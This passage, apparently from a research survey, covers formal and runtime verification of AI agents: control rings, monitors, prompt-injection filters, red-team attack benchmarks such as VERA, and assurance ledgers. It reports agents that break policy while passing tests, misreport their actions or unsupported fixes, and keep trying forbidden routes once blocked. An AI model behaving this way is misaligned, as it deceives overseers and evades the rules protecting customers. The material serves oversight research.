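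A few rules, called standing invariants, must hold at every release. The central one concerns actions. An agent can only propose an action, and a component called the control ring decides whether to allow it. If it does, it issues a single-use token for that action, and the component that carries out actions refuses anything without a matching token. Soni checks three invariants on a model of this machinery:

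- No action happens without a valid token from an "allow" verdict.
- An agent does nothing more once a supervisor has paused or stopped it.
- No token works twice.

### Searching every state of a small model

The method is bounded model checking. A program starts from the model's initial state, tries every possible move, and repeats this from each new state until it finds no more. Whoever writes the model limits its size so that the search can finish.

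The edit tool with the operations `choose`, `check` and `write` has few enough states to search by hand. Its target can be unset, inside the project folder or outside it, and `checked` can be true or false, so there are six possible states. The tool can reach only four of them, and "outside and checked" is not one of those, so the tool never writes outside the folder.

With the earlier bug, in which `choose` no longer resets `checked`, the search finds a violation in four steps:

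```
choose(inside file) -> check -> choose(outside file) -> write
```

The program tries all shorter runs before longer ones, so this is the shortest possible failure.

The broken tool also tests the checker. Suppose a typo makes the checker look for writes to "outsde", a location that does not exist. It would rightly report that the correct tool is safe, but it would also report that the broken tool is safe, which would expose the error.

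Soni's model has 291 reachable states, and the three invariants hold in all of them. The checker also runs on a broken variant of the model for each invariant. It found an action that bypassed the control ring in 4 steps, an agent that kept acting after a stop order in 8, and a reused token in 5. The test suite requires the checker to reject all three variants, so a change that stopped it from detecting these violations would block the release.

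The model leaves out the learned component that scores how risky an action is. If that component rates a dangerous action as harmless, the control ring issues a token, the action goes ahead, and all three invariants still hold.

### Replaying traces of the real code

A model is little use if the code behaves differently, so trace replay compares the two. The running code logs its events, and a program tries to match each event to a move that the model allows at that point. If no move fits, the code has departed from the model, and the build fails.

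The model correctly rejected one handmade trace of a bypass and accepted all of the million traces Soni replayed, which Soni describes as "synthetic but legal". If the generator followed the model's own rules, the model would accept those million traces whatever the real code does.

Traces from running code are more informative. *Smart Casual Verification of the Confidential Consortium Framework* (2024) describes how engineers tested a Microsoft system in which several servers keep copies of the same log, then replayed the traces against a model of it. When a server rejected a message, the leading server's record of how much that server had stored stayed the same in the model but could decrease in the code. The engineers changed one line of the model to match the code, and a search then found a 34-state run in which the leader wrongly treated entries as permanently stored. Existing tests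 had already triggered another serious bug, but their assertions were too weak to detect it. Before introducing replay, the engineers had been fixing faults that existed only in the model, while the code contained bugs that checking the model could not find. Getting most traces to match took about two engineer-months.

A model that allows everything passes replay, because it accepts every trace. In *Specula*, Cheng, Su and colleagues (2026) use AI agents to write models of existing software, and they warn that an agent may loosen a model just to make the traces fit. They combine replay with model checking because a model that is too loose will usually reach a forbidden state. Their system found 249 bugs in 48 programs and reproduced all of them in the real code.

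### Six more releases by one author

Soni's suite had 122 tests after the first six gates and 563 after six more releases, which added rules for areas including memory, tool use and self-improvement. Soni lists 40 broken variants, including the original three, and the checkers rejected all of them.

Soni's main evidence for the method is that the original invariants survived all six releases unchanged. This is limited evidence because the search examines the model, not the runtime. If nobody edits the model, the search will find the same 291 states each time, whatever the new code does. Only trace replay, ordinary tests and live monitoring could reveal that a new feature bypasses the control ring, and the monitors check only a sample of events. Soni also reports that six core invariants held, but the exhaustive search and the broken variants cover only three.

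One of the later gates, which lets the system adopt a change to itself only if the change brings a verified improvement, was also tested on real hardware. In that trial, a small language model's accuracy rose from 20% to 70%. The gate rejected a planted change that only made the model sound more confident and another that reduced its accuracy.

Soni acknowledges most of the limits. The searches cover small models, the largest with 291 states, and a model with two agents cannot reveal a fault that needs three. An unbounded proof, like the invariant proof for the edit tool, would remove this limit, and Soni plans to attempt one. The models leave out the learned components. Every result comes from Soni's own tests, and because Antahkarana is one person's project, the same person also chose the rules, the models and the faults. Soni has announced an open challenge for outside attackers but had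 no results from it at publication.

### Four bad prompts at a release gate

Maiorano (2026), in *LLM Readiness Harness*, planted faults in the prompt of a language model that sorts support tickets and must never ask for a password. One altered prompt skewed the sorting, and the other left out key safety instructions. The gate compared each with the current prompt on 60 customer-service tickets and 60 IT tickets, and rejected both prompts on both sets:

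| Tickets | Prompt | Obeyed policy | Sorted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service | Current | 96.7% | 28.3% |
| Customer service | Skewed | 88.3% | 35.0% |
| Customer service | No safety instructions | 0% | 35.0% |
| IT | Current | 93.3% | 38.3% |
| IT | Skewed | 91.5% | 37.3% |
| IT | No safety instructions | 0% | 40.0% |

The prompt without safety instructions sorted tickets slightly better than the current one, so a gate that measured only accuracy would have approved it.

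But a gate that rejected every change would also have stopped all four, and Maiorano reports no acceptable change that passed. The paper describes policy compliance as a hard requirement that no run with violations can meet. Taken literally, this requirement would also rule out the current prompt, which violated the policy on two customer-service tickets and four IT tickets.

If the gate instead allows a small drop, its decision rests on very little evidence. The skewed prompt's IT results are consistent with five violations among 59 tickets, one more violation than the current prompt had. (One ticket has apparently dropped out of the total, as the missing checks did on the healthcare platform.) An ordinary revision of the prompt, which Maiorano tested elsewhere in the paper, did worse than the planted fault, obeying the policy on 85% to 90.5% of IT tickets. A developer has to submit both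 good and bad versions to show that a gate can tell them apart.

The harness also calculates an overall readiness score, a weighted average of whichever measurements are present. Suppose a system scores 0.9 on everything except faithfulness to its sources, where it scores 0.2. With the weights for risk-averse users, its overall score is 0.76. If the faithfulness test crashes and returns nothing, the score rises to 0.90. Maiorano lists missing measurements beside the score, but a gate that used only the score could pass a system because its faithfulness test crashed.

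### A classifier whose answers change nothing

A component can work perfectly and still have no effect on the system around it. *Deletion Is Not Substitution* (Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş, 2026) reports such a component in BARBICAN, the same group's prompt-injection filter. Rules that need little compute decide the clear cases and send doubtful inputs to a classifier. BARBICAN blocks any input that is still unresolved after that.

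Of 25,000 test prompts, 7,453 reached BARBICAN's classifier, and about 97% of these were attacks. Forcing the classifier to answer "attack" every time changed only 12 of BARBICAN's decisions, all for the better, while forcing it to answer "harmless" changed 140, all for the worse. The classifier's answers could therefore affect only 152 inputs, all of them attacks, so even a perfect classifier could do no better than one that always answered "attack". A much stronger replacement correctly recognised 202 harmless inputs, but BARBICAN still blocked all of them.

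Testing the classifier alone cannot reveal this, because the cause lies in the rules that act on its answers. The researchers' substitution gate looks for it in three steps:

1. Run the system normally and with the classifier always answering "harmless", then work out what would happen if it always answered "attack".
2. Fail the build unless the real classifier does significantly better than both constants.
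3. If at least 25 harmless inputs depend on the classifier's answer, also require it to beat random answers.

They tried the gate on a simulated filter built from public classifiers, in 42 configurations that they had not used to tune it. They planted four faults in each and compared the gate with two other checks. One looks for worse overall results than a known good version, and the other monitors how well the classifier separates attacks from harmless inputs. The table gives the number of configurations in which each check detected the fault:

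| Planted fault | Substitution gate | Overall results | Classifier monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier's ranking reversed | 31 | 31 | 36 |
| Classifier's scores mostly random | 29 | 32 | 36 |
| "Harmless" answers never release anything | 42 | 20 | 0 |
| Classifier's threshold moved | 8 | 15 | 0 |

Only the substitution gate always found the disconnected classifier, but the other checks did better on most of the remaining faults. The gate passed all 17 undamaged classifiers that clearly beat both constants. In the other 25 configurations, it flagged the classifier even without a planted fault, because the classifier added no clear benefit. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş do not count these as false alarms, but a developer who wanted to keep such a classifier would have to declare it redundant to keep the build from always failing. They tested only four kinds of fault on one simulated filter.

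### Choosing which faults to plant

Results like these depend heavily on the faults planted. The prompt without safety instructions broke the policy on every ticket, so any working check would detect it. A prompt that broke the policy on 1% of tickets would have a 55% chance of getting through 60 tickets without a violation, and so of passing even a gate that allows no failures, as pass^k does. Planting faults of different strengths would show a developer how weak a fault can be before the gate misses it.

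Some faults stay hidden because ordinary tests never provoke them. Kahani and Bagherzadeh (2026), in *Mutation Testing for Multi-Agent Workflows*, planted 1,084 faults in ten systems of cooperating AI agents. In one system, an agent that answers customers' questions has no permission to change seat bookings. If a fault grants that permission, the agent still answers questions normally, and a test detects the fault only if it tries to get the agent to change a booking. Three test suites modelled on common practice caught 40% to 56% of the faults that let an agent make a forbidden tool call. A fourth suite, which probed every restriction, caught 100%, but only because the researchers excluded faults that none of its probes could detect.

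For the same reason, Soni's checkers may miss real faults even though they caught all 40 broken variants. Each variant violates a rule that Soni had already written, using moves already in the model. The edit tool's model has no moves for other programs, so no variant of `choose`, `check` or `write` will reveal that another program could swap in a symbolic link between `check` and `write`.

Developers can get less predictable faults to test with from past incidents or from people who did not design the system. Before the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's testers had no reason to plant a package registry that forwards requests to other servers. They could add one now to see whether their checks catch that route, though the next agent may find a different one.

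## Programs that judge agent runs: VERA and the assurance ledger

Planting a fault is informative only if a program can recognise the harm that follows. For the file-editing agent, the program can compare two lists of files. An agent that reads email, moves money and changes customer records can do harm in far more ways, and each needs its own check. VERA, the system of "executable safety cases" from Feng and colleagues, produces many such checks, called verifiers, and pairs each with its own harmful goal and starting state.

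### What VERA's verifiers look at

Feng and colleagues started from about 800 research papers. A language model sorted their contents into 124 kinds of harm, 77 methods of attack and 30 kinds of environment, such as email or banking. Each new category needed support from at least five papers or attack scenarios, so the lists lag behind new risks. The software then combined the three lists and dropped combinations that made no sense or repeated others. This left 39,078 candidate goals, of which 1,600 became complete tests.

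In a fraud test, for instance, the starting state might include a pending payment. A second language model, the control agent, plays the attacker for up to ten turns of conversation. Afterwards, the verifier could check the bank's records to see whether the money went to the wrong account.

A verifier can draw on the final state of the environment, the log of tool calls and the agent's replies. VERA ranks them in that order and uses the first one that is enough to reach a verdict. The replies come last because an agent may write that it refused a transfer after making it, or report a transfer that never happened. The log is more reliable, but it records only what the agent requested, and the bank may have rejected the request. VERA bases its verdict on the replies only when a reply is itself the harm, such as when it contains a password.

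VERA's ranking can miss harm that leaves no trace in the final state. Suppose the file-editing agent deletes a file outside its folder and later puts it back. The final state matches the starting state, so a verifier that compares the two reports no violation, and the ranking doesn't call for checking the log.

The team tested four agent frameworks, including Claude Code and Codex. Attacks succeeded in an average of 93.9% of runs when the attacker controlled the user's messages and could alter some of the tools' output, and 90.6% when the attacker controlled only the messages. These rates are for agents under persistent attack, so they do not measure how often the agents cause harm in ordinary use.

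### Who checks the verifier

Language models write both the starting states and the verifiers. VERA saves them as code and replays them unchanged, which makes the verdicts repeatable, including any errors caused by a faulty verifier.

Models often write bad verifiers. In *VerifierBench* (2026), verifiers written by four models rejected between 23% and 41% of the cases they should have accepted. Those written by GPT-6 Astra rejected 545 of 1,566 such cases. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a research synthesis on such errors, cites a study in which 61.9% of model-written repair tests were defective and rejected the reference solution. A VERA verifier with this fault would fail to confirm a real violation.

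People make the opposite mistake too. *Veritas* (2026) reports an audit of DeepSWE, a programming benchmark with hand-written checks. On 36 of its 106 tasks, the correct solution still got full marks with one piece removed. The audit counted a defect only after running a counterexample against the real verifier. This is the planted-fault method applied to one verifier at a time.

VERA also has a harmless version of each test, in which the agent only has to complete a legitimate task. The agents passed 70.5% of these. Feng and colleagues attribute the low figure to the stricter verifiers, which require every part of the task to be right, but they acknowledge that a faulty starting state or verifier can also cause a failure. They do not report comparing the verifiers' verdicts with human ones.

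Another problem is that many runs never reach the verifier, which checks a run only when the control agent reports that its attack succeeded. If the control agent reports failure, VERA records the tested agent as safe without verifying the report. VERA therefore relies on the control agent's word in these runs, even though it ranks the tested agent's own statements last as evidence.

The rule guards against exaggerated attack rates. At 93.9%, a few missed violations would change little, but they matter more for a safe agent. If the control agent reports 2 successes in 1,000 runs, both genuine, and overlooks 3 others, the recorded rate is 0.2% while the true rate is 0.5%. A developer who wants to use VERA's results in a safety case should apply the verifier to every run, which takes little compute because the verifier is an ordinary program.

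### A rule about the order of events

Some requirements cannot be checked from the final state. τ²-bench is a benchmark in which an agent helps a simulated customer, and its score depends on whether the task ended correctly. In its telecom tasks, company policy forbids restoring a suspended line whose contract has ended. In one recorded run, the agent looked up a suspended line and read that its contract had ended. It then took payment for an overdue bill, restored the line and passed the customer to a human colleague. The run got full marks because the score required only the hand-over.

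Agents often complete a task while breaking a procedure they were supposed to follow. In *Willful Disobedience* (2026), a checking tool called AgentPex found at least one broken procedure in 48 of 58 runs with a perfect τ²-bench score. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) calls these runs "corrupt successes". Its method found violations in 27% to 78% of the successes reported on the older τ-bench, according to *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026).

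Huang (2026), in *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance*, uses the telecom run as the main example. In words, the rule is that once a record has shown that a line's contract has ended, the agent must never restore that line. In temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic, it becomes:

```
G  for every line L:   ended(L)  ->  G not restore(L)
```

"G" means "now and at every later point". A program checks the rule against the log. In the recorded run, `ended(L1002)` becomes true at step 10, when the record comes back. From then on `restore(L1002)` must stay false, but the agent restores the line at step 28, so the run violates the rule.

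An equivalent version looks backwards:

```
G  for every line L:   restore(L)  ->  not O ended(L)
```

"O" means "now or at some earlier point". Both versions give the same verdict on a finished run, but the second can also stop the agent before it breaks the rule. When the agent tries to restore a line, a gate can search the history for an ended contract and block the call if it finds one.

Some rules have no version that a gate can use. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) gives the example that every search must eventually be followed by a citation. The citation might still come until the run ends, so the software postpones the check. Refusing calls also can't make an agent take a required step, such as running a diagnostic after each repair.

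### What a log cannot decide

The telecom rule refers to what the record showed. The company presumably cares about a stricter rule, that the agent never restores a line whose contract has actually ended. Two runs can have identical logs, in which the record shows a current contract and the agent restores the line, even though the contract is current in the first run and ended yesterday in the second, where nobody has updated the database. The stricter rule allows the first run and forbids the second, but a checker that reads only the log has to give both the same verdict, so it will be wrong about one of them.

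Huang proves that, in general, a checker can always be right about a property only if any two runs that look the same to it either both have the property or both lack it. Making the checker more intelligent does not remove this limit. The checker needs another observation, such as a direct feed from the contracts department.

The person or program judging a run can also have information that the agent lacked. Four of the twenty telecom rules depend on the true cause of the customer's fault, which the benchmark records but never reveals to the agent. These four rules account for 307 of the 540 violations of substantive rules in Huang's test. The agent might have found the cause with better diagnosis, so it may still be to blame, but a gate with only the agent's information could not enforce these rules as written.

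In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) used an existing temporal logic monitor to check recorded runs from AgentDojo, a security benchmark. Their general rules require approval before risky actions, such as payments or deletions. In AgentDojo, the user sends one message and the agent cannot ask for approval afterwards, so none of the 6,899 runs contains an approval. The rules therefore flagged every risky action, regardless of what came before it. They caught 70.1% of successful attacks but also flagged 29.3% of harmless runs, and a list of forbidden words would have done equally well.

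The rules worked better where the log held relevant history. In the banking tasks, the researchers flagged a payment only if the payee had never appeared in the customer's account data. False alarms fell from 44% to 24% of harmless runs, while detection fell from 79% to 70%. The history has to be trustworthy, since an attacker may be able to write to it. The monitor became much harder to fool once it accepted only answers to lookups that the agent had actually made.

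None of the three security benchmarks examined records when events happened, so rules with time limits, such as "consent within the last 24 hours", could not be tested on them. Kekatos and colleagues propose twelve fields for every log entry, including a time and an approval number. The runs must also include a conversation in which the user can give approval. In τ-bench, where the agent has to ask before changing anything, 52.5% of 1,980 runs contain explicit permission before a change.

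### Four strengths of claim and three statuses

Different checkers also support different kinds of conclusion. A gate that refuses every forbidden call and a test in which no forbidden call happened might both appear in a report as "zero violations". Huang's assurance ledger keeps them apart by giving each piece of evidence one of four strengths:

| Strength | What the evidence supports | Telecom example |
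|---|---|---|
| Exact | The rule holds on every run of a stated system, under stated assumptions | A gate refuses to restore a line after the record has shown an ended contract |
| On a named test suite | The rule applied in at least a set number of the recorded runs, and none broke it | The agent never made two tool calls in one message in 456 runs |
| Risk bound | The chance of a violation is below a stated level, with stated confidence, for a stated mix of tasks | None available |
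| Descriptive | A summary of past data that does not by itself meet a requirement | A monitor's alarms came before a certain share of failures |

For each requirement, someone decides in advance which strength is needed and for which system. The ledger then assigns one of three statuses. A requirement is *established* if the evidence meets that standard. It is *addressed but not established* if one of the available methods could settle it but the evidence is missing, too weak or contrary. It is *unaddressed* if none of the methods could settle it. These entries from the telecom ledger show all three:

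| Requirement | System | Strength needed | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check data usage before selling a top-up | As released | Test suite | Established: applied in 181 runs, no violations |
| Don't restore a line after the record shows an ended contract | As released | Test suite | Addressed but not established: 30 violations |
| The same rule | With a gate | Exact | Established, under assumptions |
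| Don't restore a line whose contract has actually ended | Either | Exact | Unaddressed |
| Keep the chance of breaking any rule below a limit | As released | Risk bound | Unaddressed |

The second and third rows concern the same rule but different systems. The ledger does not let a developer combine the gate's guarantee with test results from the ungated agent, because a refused call changes the rest of the run. The guarantee also assumes that every relevant call goes through the gate and that the gate keeps the full history.

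The middle status covers both a rule that the agent broke in 30 of the 32 runs where it applied and a rule that nobody has tested. A reader has to look at the reason beside the entry to tell them apart.

### 456 telecom runs, four checkers

Huang tried the ledger on 456 published τ²-bench runs, which cover 114 telecom tasks with four attempts each. The agent was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, and GPT-4.1 played the customer. The checkers came in one at a time:

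| Checker | Runs flagged | Total after adding it | Flagged by no other checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| The benchmark's outcome check | 231 | 231 | 7 |
| Rule checker | 338 | 391 | 95 |
| Support checker | 117 | 401 | 5 |
| Failure predictor | 183 | 407 | 6 |

The rule checker tests nineteen rules from the company's policy and troubleshooting guide. A person audited the wording of the rules first. The checker contributed by far the most. The runs that only it flagged include 22 in which the agent restored a line whose contract had ended and still got full marks.

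The support checker examines an agent's reasons for acting. In one run, the agent read twice that a customer had used 8.7 of 15 gigabytes and told the customer that plenty was left. It then sold the customer another gigabyte for $2. The agent broke no rule, because it had checked the usage and the price, and the top-up was below the permitted size. But the only good reason for a top-up is that the customer has run out of data, and both of the agent's usage readings showed that this customer had not.

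To express this, Huang adds a second layer to the logic. It records which facts and claims each action rests on. When new information contradicts a fact, the fact loses its standing, and so does everything that rests on it, much as a defeater removes support from a claim. An action is "grounded" if it has a reason and everything beneath that reason still stands. The failure is then a short formula, in which "F" means "at some point":

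```
F  for some action A:   executed(A) and not grounded(A)
```

The test used two fixed checks instead of this full structure. One required a healthy diagnostic before any claim to have fixed the fault, and the other required a reading of exhausted data before any top-up. Of the 117 runs flagged, 112 contained an unsupported claim that the fault was fixed.

The failure predictor is a simple statistical model that flags a run in progress if it resembles earlier failures. It can do so early, as when it flagged a run of more than 100 steps at step 4. But it was trained to predict failures on the outcome check, and the six runs that only it flagged all passed that check, so by that measure they were false alarms. The rise from 401 to 407 may therefore not include any bad runs.

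A gate for the ended-contract rule then refused all 30 forbidden restorations in a replay of the logs. It flagged no new runs, but it supplied the only exact claim in the ledger. The replay could not show what the agent would have done after a refusal.

### Why shared labels make one witness

The failure predictor and the outcome check flagged 161 of the same runs, compared with about 93 expected if their verdicts were unrelated. Because the predictor was trained on the outcome check's verdicts, this agreement is not independent evidence that those runs were bad. The predictor also learns to miss the failures that the outcome check misses. It raised no alarm on any of the 30 forbidden restorations. When Huang trained it on violations of that rule instead, it caught 22 of them but also raised 42 false alarms.

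The two checkers count as one piece of evidence because one got its labels from the other. Their large overlap does not prove dependence by itself, since two accurate checkers built separately for the same property would also agree more often than chance. The ledger therefore records where each piece of evidence came from.

A second rule checker, written separately from the same rule texts, agreed with the first on all 9,120 combinations of rule and run. This is good evidence that neither program has coding errors, but both would repeat any mistake in how the rules interpret the policy.

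Feng and colleagues used VERA's verdicts to train a classifier that recognises unsafe runs. The classifier mostly learned to match VERA's verdicts. Its accuracy rose from 67.0% to 93.0% on VERA's own tests, but only from 59.4% to 61.7% on R-Judge, a benchmark with labels from another source.

Overlapping errors weaken panels of model judges, just as they weaken votes among language models. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that a panel of nine provided as much evidence as 2.18 independent judges. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates the equivalent of 3.51 independent judges for a different panel of ten.

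By contrast, the rule checker and the outcome check look almost unrelated. They flagged 178 runs in common, close to the 171 expected by chance. The agent broke a rule in 77% of the runs that failed the outcome check and in 71% of those that passed, so task success is weak evidence that the agent followed the rules.

### The 49 runs that no checker flagged

The other 49 runs may still contain failures, because each of the four checkers covers only one question and does not detect failures outside it. Huang calls what the checks leave open the "residual". It includes these 49 runs, the requirements that are not established, and any requirements that nobody has written down.

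The policy has a twentieth rule, which forbids text and a tool call in the same message. The agent broke it in 452 of the 456 runs, so at least 45 of the 49 runs did break a written rule. Huang left this formatting rule out of the count because it would have flagged nearly every run. That choice is sensible, but the number 49 therefore depends on which rules somebody considered important.

More serious failures could also be among them. Someone could mislead the agent by giving it only true facts, chosen for that purpose. The agent could then follow every rule and have a reason that still stands for each action. None of the four checkers looks at where the facts came from or what was left out. An independent audit of the 49 runs could find such a case, and somebody could then write a rule and a checker for it.

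An agent can follow an established rule and still fail to achieve the rule's purpose. The agent that sold the unnecessary gigabyte had checked the customer's usage first, so its run is one of the 181 that support "check data usage before selling a top-up".

Nor can a developer fill the gap with better results on the tasks themselves. Huang states the relation as an inequality:

```
P(breaks a rule)  ≤  P(fails the task)  +  P(breaks a rule but passes the task)
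```

If tests show that the agent fails at most 1% of its tasks, the first term on the right is small, but the second could still be anything up to 100%, so someone has to measure it separately. It was large in the telecom runs, since 160 of the 225 runs that passed the outcome check broke at least one of the nineteen rules.

The study covers one older model in one field. Its checkers are simplified versions of published methods, and a model did the only audit of the support checks. The counts are therefore weak evidence about current agents, but the reasons for keeping the claims separate do not depend on the counts.

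### Runtime contracts

The gate enforces one rule. A runtime contract extends this idea to a whole job by setting conditions that the software around an agent enforces while the agent works. Song gives the contract five parts: the context the agent needs, such as the caller's authority; the request that starts the job; the acceptable outcomes; a procedure for grading the run; and limits that several contracts may share. The acceptable outcomes can include declining the request or passing it to a person, so the contract does not prescribe one sequence of calls.

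Many systems already enforce such rules. *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists several, including AgentSpec, which has its own language for writing constraints. *VIGIL* (2026) turns each decision about a call into a single query to an automated solver.

Blocking an agent's calls can leave it stuck. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, reviewed 38 studies of how to specify, verify and enforce rules for agents. In one study, a monitor stopped up to 94% of forbidden actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of their tasks both safely and correctly, because they kept trying other forbidden routes. This result comes from only one study of two models, and the reviewers gave it their lowest certainty rating. By contrast, *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) reports that small Python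 checks before each action can raise task success by preventing database changes that would make the task impossible to complete.

*SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) checks a plan before the agent acts, to try to avoid dead ends. One airline rule requires the agent, before cancelling a booking, to confirm that the passenger has not yet flown. Suppose the agent plans to look up the booking, confirm that it is less than 24 hours old and cancel it. A program verifier examines every path through the plan, finds one that reaches the cancellation without the required check, and sends the plan back for repair. During the run, a monitor blocks any call that would break a rule, and the agent can see from the plan what it can do instead. A plan can also include required later steps, such as reading a file back after writing it, which a gate alone cannot make the agent take.

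On 207 tasks with four different models, the agents never broke a written rule. With Claude Opus 4.6, they completed 90.4% of the retail tasks, compared with 46.5% for the best alternative, counting only rule-abiding runs. On long file and terminal tasks, the completion rate was only 18.6%. Because the monitor enforces the same formulas that define a violation, the absence of violations shows that the enforcement works, but not whether the formulas express the policy.

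A contract can also govern when a task counts as finished. Ng, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract*, want the software to reject an agent's "done" unless the log contains evidence that a fixed program can check without relying on the agent's account. For a bug fix, this evidence could come from a fresh run of the test suite. They examined the public documentation of 12 agent systems and found this requirement in only 2, although 11 recorded tool output and 9 recorded file changes. Most of the systems therefore already collect much of the evidence but leave the user to check it.

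All these contracts depend on someone translating a policy into formulas correctly. On one benchmark that Dantas and colleagues cite, only 25% to 34% of language models' translations into a formal planning language had the right meaning. Dantas and colleagues had a model draft their formulas, then went through each policy clause by clause and added what was missing. This took a few hours for each of the three sets of tasks, which needed 24 to 41 formulas each. They still found wrong and missing formulas when they later audited their results.

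## Language models as authors and reviewers of safety arguments

Language models can draft formulas for people to check, and they could do the same for a whole safety case. They could draft the argument, translate its claims into logic, propose defeaters, or judge whether the finished case is convincing. Researchers have tried all four, mostly with models from 2023 to 2025 that are now far behind the best. Only one of the experiments below used frontier models from 2026, and it tested translation in mathematics.

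### Drafting the argument

In *Trusta*, Chen, Deng and Du present an editor in which a language model suggests sub-claims and a person corrects them. They tested it with 20 safety experts, 20 software developers and 20 graduate students. Each participant had to reconstruct three fragments from a set of 57 published ones, and half of each group had help from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 or PaLM 2. Chen and colleagues report that the tool cut working time by more than half, and that students with the models' help came close to experts without it.

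But a fragment counted as finished once its wording was similar enough to the original, and similar wording can have the opposite meaning. In one of the team's own examples, a warehouse trolley brakes with goods on its shelf. The corrected version argues that the goods will not slide because braking produces a greater friction force than the shelf can supply. The goods would slide under exactly that condition, yet this version scored 112% of the target similarity.

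The trolley example also contains a serious omission. The claim was that the trolley can stop safely when it meets an obstacle, and the model's suggested support was reliable sensors and a good collision-detection algorithm. The goods were missing until a person added them. Chen and colleagues explain that the claim had not mentioned goods either.

A model can search a product's documents for evidence. In *An Agentic RAG and Evaluation Framework for Assurance Case Generation*, Ikhwantri, Lasa Ojanguren and colleagues (2026) had an agent based on the open model Qwen3-Coder write 70 assurance cases for a wildfire monitoring system. The cases covered seven requirements of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act. Of the 356 evidence nodes, 307 cited a document. The team points out that this count measures traceability, not correctness, because a node can cite a real test report that does not support the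 claim. The other 49 nodes may be more useful because they suggest where documentation is missing.

In *Evaluating Assurance Cases as Text-Attributed Graphs for Structure and Provenance Analysis*, Ikhwantri and Marijan (2026) compared 46 human-written assurance cases with 217 written by GPT-4o. They conclude that the model reproduces the content of a human case more reliably than its structure. On two sets of cases, GPT-4o's versions recovered 99% and 75% of the human-written nodes, but scored 0.18 and 0.50 for the links between nodes, where 1 is a perfect match.

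The 99% figure overstates how closely the drafts matched the human-written arguments. The method pairs each human-written node with a different node in the draft, and the published formula sets no minimum similarity, so a pair counts even if the two nodes have almost nothing in common. The average similarity for that set was 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. The recall figures may therefore mostly reflect how many nodes each draft had. The link scores are also doubtful, because the original drafts had no links and the researchers had GPT-4o add them afterwards.

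They also trained classifiers to tell human-written cases from machine-written ones. The best were right 97% of the time, compared with 85% for always answering "machine". However, 39 of the 46 human-written cases came from one drone dataset with its own format and no machine-written counterparts, so the classifiers may have learned to recognise the format instead of the author. None of these results shows which kind of case is better argued.

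CLARISSA's synthesis assistant relies less on what a language model generates. The conference talk *People struggle to produce good assurance cases* (Bloomfield, 2025) describes how it works. An engineer supplies the top claim, a description of the system, the evidence, any known defeaters and a set of theories, which are reusable sub-cases in Assurance 2.0. A logic program then assembles a case from them. It can generate every case that meets a constraint, pick the cheapest, and list evidence that no argument uses.

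Reviewers can then concentrate on whether the theories are valid and fit the system, and Bloomfield calls the rest "knitting". But theories can be hard to understand, and Bloomfield gave no comparison with cases written by hand. The assistant also requires claims written in logic, so a person or a program has to translate them.

### Translating claims into logic

Bloomfield tested this step on 285 claims from real safety cases. Gemini Pro reduced each claim to a subject, a verb and an object, then turned the result back into a sentence to compare with the original. The new sentences kept the meaning of 249 claims and changed or lost the meaning of the other 36 (13%). In one of those 36, "socio-technical-financial-political complexities" became "complexities". At a 13% error rate, a case with 50 claims would contain about six bad translations.

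The true error rate may be higher, because translating back can hide a mistake. For example, one "claim" was only the heading "Threat assessment by system architecture". If the model reads this as "the threat assessment is adequate", the reconstructed sentence will repeat the error, and a reader may not notice that adequacy was not in the original. Bloomfield also suggests that a claim that is hard to translate may itself be too complex or too vague, and so need attention.

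In the trolley example, Chen and colleagues judged that GPT-3.5 got the logic right in 13 of 20 formulas. It handled simple statements, such as a friction coefficient greater than 0.2. But it translated the top claim, that the trolley can stop safely when it meets an obstacle, as

```
trolley_mass * trolley_acceleration == ext_force + shelf_friction_force
```

A solver can work with this equation, but the equation has nothing to do with stopping or obstacles. Chen and colleagues concluded that no precise formula would fit the claim. The solver was useful for the claims that people could correct. It rejected the braking argument with a counterexample in which the trolley's speed was −2, because nobody had stated that the speed must be positive.

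A faithful translation produces a correct formula, which *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) defines as one that allows all the behaviour the author intended and nothing else. Suppose a model translates C2, the claim that the edit tool refuses every path outside the project, as "the tool refuses every path that does not begin with /project". This is too loose, because it allows an edit to /project/../secrets. "The tool refuses every path" is too strict, because it rules out a tool that edits the project's own files. No program can check for either error, because only the author knows what C2 was supposed to mean.

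A loose translation is the greater danger in a safety case, and a theorem prover will not detect it, since weaker statements are easier to prove. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives an example from mathematics in which the original theorem implies that some point on a curve is at least as high as every other. A bad translation states only that for every point, some point is at least as high, which is trivially true because each point is as high as itself.

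The same swap could turn "there is a setting in which, for every task, the agent deletes no outside file" into "for every task, there is a setting in which the agent deletes no outside file". The second claim is little help to a developer who has to choose one setting for all tasks.

Some models also repair mistakes as they translate. For *FaithformBench*, Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026) took 12,784 correct steps from mathematical arguments and made a false version of each. Eight systems translated both versions into Lean, and a prover then tried to prove or refute the translations. If the prover can prove the translation of a false step, the translator must have changed the step's meaning.

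In one example, a step assumes that 3^x = 5. A specialised translator called Kimina let x be any real number when translating the correct version of the step, but made x a whole number when translating the false version. No whole number satisfies 3^x = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false step became provable.

All four specialised translators did this often, and the one best at translating correct steps generally did it most. Claude Opus 4.7, GPT 5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did it much less. This is encouraging, but the test detects only changes that make a true statement false or a false one true.

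A translator that silently repaired an argument would defeat the purpose of checking the safety case. In the backup-tool example, the reworded C3 covered only deletions, so C1 no longer followed. If the translator restored the words "or change", the prover would approve an argument that differs from the written one.

People can catch some of these errors by trying a formula on examples. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) produces only formulas that a program can evaluate on a given input and output. An author could run the loose version of C2 on an edit to /project/../secrets and see that it wrongly allows the edit, but only if someone thinks of that example.

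### Proposing defeaters

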